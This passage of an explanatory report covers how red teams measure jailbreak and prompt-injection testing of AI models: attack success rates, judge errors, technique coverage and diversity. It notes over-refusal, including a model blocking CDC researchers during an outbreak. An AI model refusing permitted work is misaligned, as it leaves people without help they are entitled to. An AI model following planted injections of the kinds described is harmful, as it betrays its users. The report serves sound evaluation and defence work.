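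Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 49 replies per setting. The chance that a single reply was harmful stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply rose with randomness, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none. They also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, and got at least one harmful reply to 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% with a similar number of tries. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but a new jailbreak should clearly beat simple repetition to count as effective.

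The choice of requests can matter as much as the number of tries. That earlier study's 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the study's ten requests about political activity clearly broke OpenAI's rules. Counting answers to the others as successful attacks makes a model look less safe than it is.

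Using the same judge for every target doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If $\alpha$ is the true per-attempt success rate, $t$ is the share of real successes that the judge catches and $f$ is the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then on average

$$\text{reported ASR} = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe targets and still report different success rates for them. For example, attacks might truly succeed 50% of the time on both targets. On the first target's replies, the judge catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures. On the second's, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it reports success rates of 46% and 60%. Something similar has happened with real models. Judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of replying for compliance, an error they rarely made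 with other models.

If testers know $t$ and $f$ for each target, they can correct the estimate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{reported ASR}-f}{t-f}$$

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N, a method that tries many random variations of a prompt, from first place to last. It removes false successes but doesn't add back those the judge missed.

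The success rate can depend on the attacker even when the target, goals and judge stay the same. Timm and colleagues assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, such as personas and encodings. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations worked reliably, compared with 385 of 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. A report of a success rate therefore needs to specify the target, attacker, goals, budget and judge.

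### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Kaur also works out how many clean attempts a test needs before it is good evidence against a rare fault. To divide the odds of the worse hypothesis by a factor $F$, the number needed is

$$n \approx \frac{\ln F}{p_u(1-r)}$$

where $p_u$ is the unacceptable failure rate and $r$ is the acceptable rate as a fraction of it. With $r = 0.5$ and $F = 10$, a failure rate of one in 100 takes about 460 attempts, while one in 100,000 takes about 460,000. A widely used product could reach that many requests very quickly.

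A team can learn more from the same number of attempts by counting milder failures, which happen more often. For the email assistant, the team could count every time the assistant drafts a message to the attacker, even if it doesn't send it. Finding no drafts would be better evidence than finding no leaks, but it would be evidence about drafting, so the team would still have to estimate how often a draft leads to a leak.

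*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates instead. The researchers estimate the probability that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, which may be far too small to show up in a few tries. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. The logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law, so the logarithm shrinks towards zero by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

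For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a $10^{-8}$ probability of producing a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest in 10,000 will have a probability of $10^{-4.5}$, and the riskiest in 100,000 about $10^{-3.4}$, or one in 2,400. A small test with no failures could therefore still help predict failures in a larger set of queries.

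When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to separate a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to show that a target falls just below a strict limit. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, which is more plausible for accidental failures among ordinary users than for an attacker looking for untested queries.

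### Three measures in use in 2026

Gray Swan's benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse measure the chance that a single attempt breaks the model. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons, while Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The measure is simple and allows comparisons between models, but it doesn't show how much a second or hundredth attempt would raise the chance of a break.

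Gray Swan also publishes a per-attempt rate for its public contests, where each user message counts as an attempt. In a November contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. A contestant who used four messages to prepare the target and succeeded with the fifth would have a success rate of 20%, even if the same approach worked every time. The contest rate and the benchmark rate therefore measure different things. Only 1,179 contestants, about a quarter, broke anything, so the rate is also a poor guide to what a typical person could do.

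In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI estimate the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in an area such as biology or cyberattacks. They screen each combination of building blocks on eight requests, then 24, and run only the survivors on all 72. In July 2026, random search found a universal jailbreak for an average of $58 against Grok 4.5 and $278 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The team estimates that finding one this way for either model, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

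A price is easier to relate to a threat model than a percentage, since testers can compare it with what an attacker could afford. But these prices apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The tests also left out adaptive attackers, who the researchers acknowledge can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. So the $14,000 figure is a lower bound for one kind of search, and a better attacker might succeed for less.

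The judge's misses also lower the count. If it misses 23.6% of real successes, a jailbreak that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% bar. In biology the judge missed 33%, so even a jailbreak that always worked might not qualify. This weakens the finding that Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology. The comparison between models is more reliable, because the gaps are large and the judge's error rates were similar for the two models that were often jailbroken.

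Scale AI, which tests models for developers, scores the request and the response separately. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) explain that graders rate the request before seeing the response, because a dangerous response can make an innocent question look malicious. The graders then rate the response by what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. Someone who receives an explanation still has to write the code, while someone who receives working code only has to choose a target.

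The two scores together determine the severity. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted it to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a victim. Graders score whole conversations, so three harmless-looking answers that together make up an attack tool count as supplying the tool.

In September 2026, Scale ran 1,849 cyber prompts on six models. A model judge counted a reply as a violation if it was aimed at attacking and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which had open weights, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. All the closed frontier models stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%. These percentages don't weight violations by severity, so a model with fewer violations could have the more dangerous ones. Each prompt was a single message, so the results are weak evidence about attacks spread over a conversation.

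### Refusals of legitimate requests

A target that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. GPT-Red's training avoided rewarding blanket refusal by requiring defenders to finish the user's task. Testers can avoid rewarding it by counting refusals of legitimate requests as failures by the target.

The problem is especially serious in cybersecurity, where Oathout and colleagues report that most people asking for help are developers, students and defenders. A defender scans a network to find and close its openings, but an attacker can use the same scan to get in. Scale therefore writes four requests on the same topic, each riskier than the last, and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. The model fails if it refuses all four or answers all four.

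Biology has similar conflicts. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of both kinds of error, answering dangerous questions and refusing harmless ones. Models refused from under 10% to almost 100% of the dangerous questions, but a model could reach 100% by refusing to discuss biology at all, so a high score is meaningful only alongside the refusal rate for harmless questions.

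Stricter safeguards often stop more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) tested three levels of protection. The middle level caught 60% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked 6.7% of harmless ones, while the strictest resisted jailbreaks better but blocked more harmless requests. If only one request in 1,000 were malicious, the middle level would block about 110 legitimate requests for every malicious one it stopped.

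The email assistant's test set should therefore include a user who really wants to send the meeting notes to an outside consultant, as well as harmless emails that look suspicious, such as a genuine notice from the mail application. If a fix cuts the attack success rate from 15% to 1% but makes the assistant refuse a third of these legitimate requests, the company may do better to require the user's approval for mail to unfamiliar addresses.

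## How is coverage judged?

Two red teams could each break half of the email assistant's scenarios, one by sending the same fake notice every time and the other by using 15 techniques. Their attack success rates would be the same, but the second team would have given the developers much more to fix. Coverage captures this difference by measuring the share of some list that the testing has reached. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which list the team used and what counted as reaching an item.

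### Techniques tried and techniques that worked

A team can count every technique it has tried or only those that worked. Damianakis and Psounis count successes:

$$\text{technique coverage} = \frac{\text{techniques with at least one successful attack on the target}}{\text{techniques in the catalogue}}$$

A high value means the attacker was versatile and the target was weak in many ways. A low value could come from either a strong target or a poor attacker. For example, AUTOPI's sweep of PIAtlas reached 31 of the 34 techniques (91%) against Qwen3.6-35B but only nine (26%) against Claude Haiku 5.5. The sweep worked through the whole list in the 91 Haiku scenarios it couldn't break, so the low figure probably reflects the target's resistance more than a lack of attempts. But the sweep succeeded only six times against Haiku, which limited how many techniques could appear.

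A report that counts planned attempts can also overstate how much testing was done. On the benchmark IPI Arena, the model that wrote AUTOPI's attacks objected to some of the goals and produced no usable text for 24% of the attempts in the sweep. Scenarios that stayed unbroken got an average of 378 runs instead of the planned 529.

Measured coverage also depends on the level of detail used. The same Qwen run covered all six classes in PIAtlas, 91% of the techniques and 59% of the sub-techniques (78 of 132), so a company could truthfully advertise any of these figures.

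Technique coverage also gives credit to every technique in a successful attack, whether or not it made a difference.

Besides wording, a team testing the email assistant should cover harms, delivery routes and settings, and keep a separate list of each, as in this invented example.

| List | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 20 of the 34 in PIAtlas, of which three worked | 14 techniques |
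| Harms | Theft of the notes | Deleted calendar entries, runaway costs |
| Delivery routes | Email bodies, calendar invitations | Web pages, shared documents, stored memory |
| Settings | English, approval switched off | Other languages, approval switched on |

A team can test every technique and every route but still miss most combinations of the two. Suppose it tries all 34 techniques by email, then sends the fake notice through the other six routes listed earlier. These 40 tests cover only 17% of the 238 possible technique-route pairs. The untested pairs may matter, since attack texts that work in tool results can fail almost completely in tool descriptions, and the reverse could also happen.

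### Why leaving out a technique flatters the target

A target is only as strong as its resistance to the technique that works best against it. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios that the target survives when an attacker does its best using only class $c$. If $C$ is the set of all classes and $S$ is the set that the team tested, then

$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \ge \min_{c \in C} R_c$$

Leaving out a class of attack can make the worst case look better but never worse, because the worst case is the lowest score among the classes tested. Suppose an email assistant survives 80% of scenarios against persuasion, 70% against faked sources and 40% against obfuscation. A team that skips obfuscation would report a worst case of 70%, when the true worst case is 40%. If it skipped persuasion instead, it would still report 40%.

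Even the minimum over all classes can overstate robustness, because real attackers can switch between classes. In the same example, faked sources break 30% of the scenarios and obfuscation breaks 60%. If the two break entirely different scenarios, an attacker who uses both breaks 90%, and the assistant survives only 10%.

The Gemini 3.8 Flash figures mentioned earlier show that the gap can be large. Damianakis and Psounis take them from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model withstood general adaptive search in 60% of scenarios, but it withstood attacks that used only invented conversation turns in 36%. The 60% figure therefore overestimated the model's robustness to the best possible attacker by at least 24 percentage points.

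The inequality applies to the worst case, not to averages. If fake notices succeed 40% of the time and French instructions never succeed, a test set with equal numbers of each has an average success rate of 20%. Dropping the French instructions raises the average to 40% and makes the target look worse. A developer could also lower the average by adding techniques that rarely work, which is a good reason to report results for each class separately.

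### Two audits of public benchmarks

Iyer and colleagues used their grid of four attacker targets and six techniques to check what public benchmarks test. For each benchmark, they listed the attack methods, matched each method to a catalogue entry and found that entry's cell in the grid. A cell counted as fully covered if the benchmark had at least five methods there or a dedicated set of tests, and as partly covered if it had one to four methods.

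The analysis concentrated on three benchmarks. HarmBench, which has 18 attack methods, tests whether models produce harmful content and covers four of the 24 cells, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test agents with indirect prompt injections that aim to hijack tools or steal data, and they add two cells. Together the three benchmarks cover at most six cells (25%), or four if partial coverage doesn't count. Three more jailbreak benchmarks added no new cells.

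The two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover the same two cells, and HarmBench shares no cells with either, although Iyer and colleagues describe these three main benchmarks as having no cells in common. The overlap is useful because testers can compare results from two independent benchmarks in those cells. They can't use these benchmarks to make the same comparison between jailbreaks and attacks on agents.

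Weighting the cells by their number of catalogue entries gives a very different figure of about 80%, because the six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 entries. Nearly all of these 409 are jailbreaks, since the four HarmBench cells hold 364.

The 25% figure is more useful to a company that wants to know how many kinds of threat have any public test, because it counts rarely studied and popular threats equally. The 80% figure shows how much of the research lies in areas that the benchmarks touch, which could help someone comparing a new jailbreak with earlier work. Neither figure measures the share of techniques that the benchmarks test, since HarmBench's 18 methods can exercise only a small part of the 364 entries in its cells.

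The 25% figure gives every cell equal weight, even though some cells matter much more than others for a particular product and five contain no entries.

The grid is most useful for finding whole areas without tests. None of the six benchmarks covers service disruption, although Iyer and colleagues cite an attack that reduced a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. Adding a few attack texts to an existing benchmark wouldn't close this gap, because the benchmark would also have to measure cost and delay. Tests of model internals would need access to the weights, but a benchmark could use much the same setup as today's agent tests to check whether a planted email makes an assistant write forbidden content.

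Companies may have private tests for the missing areas, so the audit shows only what the public benchmarks omit.

Damianakis and Psounis audited the wording of attacks. They found that the agent benchmarks commonly used to test defences contain only two to four of the six classes of technique in PIAtlas. AgentDojo's standard attack uses five of the 34 techniques, from three classes. A developer who trained a model to resist that attack alone might get an excellent score without addressing obfuscation or false situations.

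A benchmark can do well in one audit and badly in the other. For example, an agent benchmark could include 30 wordings of an injection and still fill only one cell of Iyer and colleagues' grid. Another could use a single plain command for tool hijacking, data theft and disruption.

### Counting combinations

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts combinations of a consequence, a method and an environment, which is the place where the injection reaches the agent. For the email assistant, one combination might be stealing the notes through a fake notice in a calendar invitation. ASPIRE first reads a description of the agent and its tools, then lists possible consequences, methods and environments. It picks a combination and writes the injection, along with an ordinary user request that should lead the agent to read the injection.

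A combination counts as one vulnerability if at least one test succeeds, however many times the attack works afterwards. To confirm a success, the software checks that the harmful action took place and that the record links it to the injected text.

ASPIRE has two components that propose tests. One explores unconfirmed combinations, while the other exploits promising ones by repairing failed tests and trying confirmed attacks in new places. The researchers ran each component alone and then both together.

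| Search | Share of tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploring only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploring alone found far more vulnerabilities than exploiting alone, despite its lower success rate. Part of the gap is due to the experiment's design, because the exploiting component could work only on candidates from the initial analysis. The combined search may also have benefited from proposing more tests, since each component can propose up to eight per round.

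Measuring coverage can also change which defence looks best. PIGuard, a classifier that flags injections, lowered ASPIRE's success rate on AgentDojo from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis report that MELON removed more of the unique vulnerabilities (18.8%) than PIGuard did (12.5%). The difference is about six vulnerabilities, so another run might reverse the order. None of the defences tested reduced the number of methods that worked.

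The 96 vulnerabilities involve fewer than 96 techniques. Four consequences, four methods and six environments would be enough to produce that many combinations. The same fake notice counts once in an email and again in an invitation. Counting it twice makes sense for a developer who has to fix both routes, but it would exaggerate how much the wording varies.

ASPIRE also invents some of its methods for each target, so there is no fixed total from which to calculate a share. Coverage of tools and environments is easier to calculate because an agent has a known number of each. ASPIRE reached 98.4% of the tools and all of the environments. But its success rates are hard to compare with those of other attackers because it writes the user's request as well as the injection, which the outsider in the email example cannot do.

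### Evenness

Two attackers can have the same coverage even if one of them hardly ever uses most of its techniques. He, Mitra and colleagues therefore also measure how evenly the vulnerabilities are spread, using normalised entropy:

$$H = \frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k}{\ln K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of categories and $p_k$ is the share of vulnerabilities in category $k$. The result is 1 if the categories are equally common and 0 if all vulnerabilities fall into one. For example, 100 vulnerabilities split equally among four categories score 1, but a split of 97, 1, 1 and 1 scores only 0.12, even though it also covers all four categories.

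The vulnerabilities ASPIRE found were scored on how evenly they were spread across types of consequence. They scored 0.90 when Gemini 3.7 Flash ran the attacks and 0.59 when the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did. The two models varied their methods about equally, but the smaller one kept causing the same few kinds of harm, which a count of techniques would not have shown.

### Measuring variety without a catalogue

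AUTOPI uses PIAtlas to write its attacks, so measuring its coverage with PIAtlas is somewhat circular. Damianakis and Psounis therefore added a check that doesn't use a catalogue. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, such that similar texts get similar vectors. If $x_i$ is the vector for attack $i$, scaled to length one, the average distance between $k$ attacks is

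$$\bar d = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - x_i \cdot x_j\right)$$

They also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different texts a collection contains. It is 1 for a collection of identical texts and $k$ for $k$ texts that have nothing in common.

Before embedding the texts, the researchers replaced goals, names and addresses with placeholders. They also prompted the embedding model to represent a text's rhetorical strategy rather than its topic. Otherwise, the same fake notice would look different depending on whether it was used to request the meeting notes or a deletion.

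The diversity results depended on the embedding model. With the main model, 98 successful attacks from AUTOPI's sweep had an average distance of 0.47, compared with 0.45 for PIMiner, and both had a Vendi score of 9.7. With a second model, PIMiner was clearly ahead. AUTOPI led with both models once the researchers excluded scenarios that AgentDojo's standard attack had already broken. This is moderate evidence that AUTOPI's attacks are varied, but it would be hard to use it to rank the two methods.

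Attackers can also inflate measures of diversity. Damianakis and Psounis cite experiments in which RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, increased its measured diversity by changing letter case and adding irrelevant opening words. These edits don't create a new technique, so they wouldn't raise technique coverage.

Vector similarity can mislead even when nobody is deliberately gaming it. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that two attacks can have similar vectors but manipulate the agent in different ways, or have very different vectors but use the same strategy. In their work on PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis grouped attack templates by their vectors alone and found that the groups matched the catalogue's labels about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Embeddings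 therefore capture a good deal of how an attack is built, which makes them a reasonable second check but a poor reward for training an attacker.

### Samples of equal size

An attacker with 500 successes has had more chances to show a rare technique than one with 100. The number of techniques in a sample grows with the sample's size, and so does the Vendi score, so a fair comparison of attackers needs the same number of successes from each. Ecologists also equalize sample sizes when they compare the number of species in two forests, a method called rarefaction.

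Damianakis and Psounis repeatedly drew 98 successes at random from each attacker and averaged the number of techniques.

| Attacker | Techniques in all successes | Average in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, sweeping and rewriting | 31 | 22.9 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 18.9 |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 16.5 |
| AUTOPI, improving the seed | 20 | 14.9 |

AUTOPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to two and a half. Most of PIMiner's techniques appeared within 98 successes, with few new ones after that, while AUTOPI's sweep kept finding more. So the sweep's main advantage is in techniques that rarely succeed, which a small sample tends to miss.

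The ranking of attackers can reverse when samples are very small. Eight AgentDojo successes from PIMiner contain 14.3 different techniques on average, and eight from AUTOPI contain 10.1, because a typical PIMiner attack combines more techniques. AUTOPI leads only once each attacker has about 60 successes. Reporting the number of techniques at 10, 50, 100 and 500 successes would be more informative than any single comparison.

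Labelling errors matter most for rare techniques, since one wrong label can add a technique to the total. For AUTOPI and the methods compared with it, three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each attack, and a label usually counted if at least two calls gave it. Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of these calls, so the coverage figures leave out about 10% of the scenarios that PIMiner broke on AgentDojo and 5% of those that Climbing the Hill broke. The figures could therefore miss a few of the techniques these two methods used.

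### Estimating what a search has missed

A red team also has to decide when to stop looking. Biologists who collect butterflies have a similar problem. If they have caught many species only once, the next butterfly may well belong to a new species. The Good-Turing estimate turns this idea into a probability. Software testers use it in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, to estimate the chance that another input will reveal something new.

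Suppose a team has $n$ successful attacks, and $f_1$ of them show a technique that appears in no other success. Then

$$P(\text{the next success shows a new technique}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

If five of 98 successes show such a technique, the chance is $5/98$, or about 5%. When each success is compared with the other 97, five of the 98 show something new. The next success is in almost the same position, except that it is compared with 98 earlier ones.

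A team can use this estimate to decide when to stop. If each successful attack has a 5% chance of using a new technique, the team would need about 20 more successes to find one. If 15% of its runs succeed, that means about 130 runs, and the team can decide whether a new technique is worth that many. The estimate rests on only five attacks, so the true chance could easily be half or twice as large.

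The estimate assumes that the successes are independent draws from a process that doesn't change. Automated attackers usually violate this assumption. An attacker that learns from its results changes its methods, and one that rewrites a successful attack produces successes that resemble each other. AUTOPI's sweep has a different problem, because a technique's place in the list affects how often it appears. The estimate is better suited to many independent testers, or to a program that picks techniques at random throughout.

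A Good-Turing estimate also describes only what the same attacker would find next. AUTOPI's search looked complete at 20 techniques when it improved AgentDojo's standard attack, but adding the sweep raised the total to 32. A low estimate would have justified stopping that search, but not concluding that the target had no other weaknesses.

The estimate also doesn't give the number of missing techniques. A 5% chance of finding a new technique could come from one that accounts for 5% of successes or from 50 that account for 0.1% each. The estimate is almost useless for a target that has hardly ever failed, because there are too few successes to compare.

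Researchers have applied Good-Turing estimation to language models for other purposes. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) uses the share of facts that appear only once in the training data to set a lower limit on how often certain models will hallucinate. The published coverage measures for AUTOPI and ASPIRE don't include a Good-Turing estimate. Damianakis and Psounis already have labelled successes from several attackers, so they could test one with little extra work by computing it from the first half of a run and checking it against the second half.

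### Training on a narrow set of attacks

Developers often train the next model on the attacks that a red team found, which can leave that model vulnerable to the kinds of attack the team missed. He, Wang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a set of fixed attacks and new ones from RL-Hammer. In this experiment, as mentioned earlier, training on attacks clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

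The training helped overall, lowering the average success rate across all the unseen fixed attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%. The rise for one family could be chance, since it is only about 1.6 standard errors if the researchers used all 420 of their test cases. The experiment shows that narrow training protects a model unevenly, but not that it generally makes a model less safe.

Training also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 61.9% to 49.5%. An attacker that used evolutionary search still succeeded 40.0% of the time after training, down from 57.5%.

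The team then tried rewarding the attacker for variety. A language model described the strategy behind each attack, and the attacker got a higher reward if earlier strategies didn't explain the new one. They split each run into phases and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase. Without the variety reward, the success rate of an unseen attack family against these defenders rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. The run with the reward started much worse and ended only five percentage points better, so this too is fairly weak evidence.

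A fairer comparison would keep the number of training examples the same and change only their variety. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of jailbreaks that did this and found that models resisted unseen attacks better when the training examples covered more skills. They have not trained a defender on AUTOPI's attacks, so it remains untested whether doing so would produce a safer model than training on attacks from a system with narrower coverage but a higher success rate.

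Besides rewarding variety, He, Wang and colleagues trained the model to check, before each action, whether the action followed from the user's request. This lowered the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%, a much larger improvement than the reward for variety produced. An attacker who rewords a planted email can't change what the user asked for. Evolutionary search still succeeded 27.5% of the time, so the check didn't remove the need for varied attacks.

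### What a coverage statement should contain

Damianakis and Psounis want benchmarks to publish the techniques in their attack sets, and evaluations to report coverage and the results for each class alongside the success rate. A reader also needs the catalogue's version, the level of detail, the number of attempts per technique, the attacker's access and the reasons for any exclusions. For the email assistant, an invented statement could be as short as this:

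> The team tested release 2.1 with user approval switched off. The attacker could send twenty emails but could not see replies, and the only goal was to steal the meeting notes. The team tried 20 of PIAtlas's 34 techniques in English, running each one ten times in email bodies and ten times in calendar invitations. It did not have time to test the other 14. Three of the techniques it tried worked.

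Readers can use the number of runs to judge the failures. A technique that works in 10% of runs has about a 12% chance of failing all 20 ($0.9^{20}$), so two of the 17 techniques that failed could easily work that often. If the team had stated only that it "covered 20 techniques", a reader couldn't tell whether each had one run or a thousand.

A catalogue contains only the techniques that people have thought of and listed so far, so coverage can fall simply because the list grows. If a later edition of PIAtlas had 40 techniques, AUTOPI's 31 successes against Qwen3.6-35B would amount to 78% coverage instead of 91%, even if the attacks and the target stayed the same.

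Some faults are also unrelated to the property that a catalogue sorts by. EchoLeak depended on an unusual way of writing links and on a trusted Microsoft service that fetched outside addresses. A team could try every construction in PIAtlas without finding either. It therefore makes sense to have some testers work without a catalogue, and to record how many of the faults they find are missing from it.
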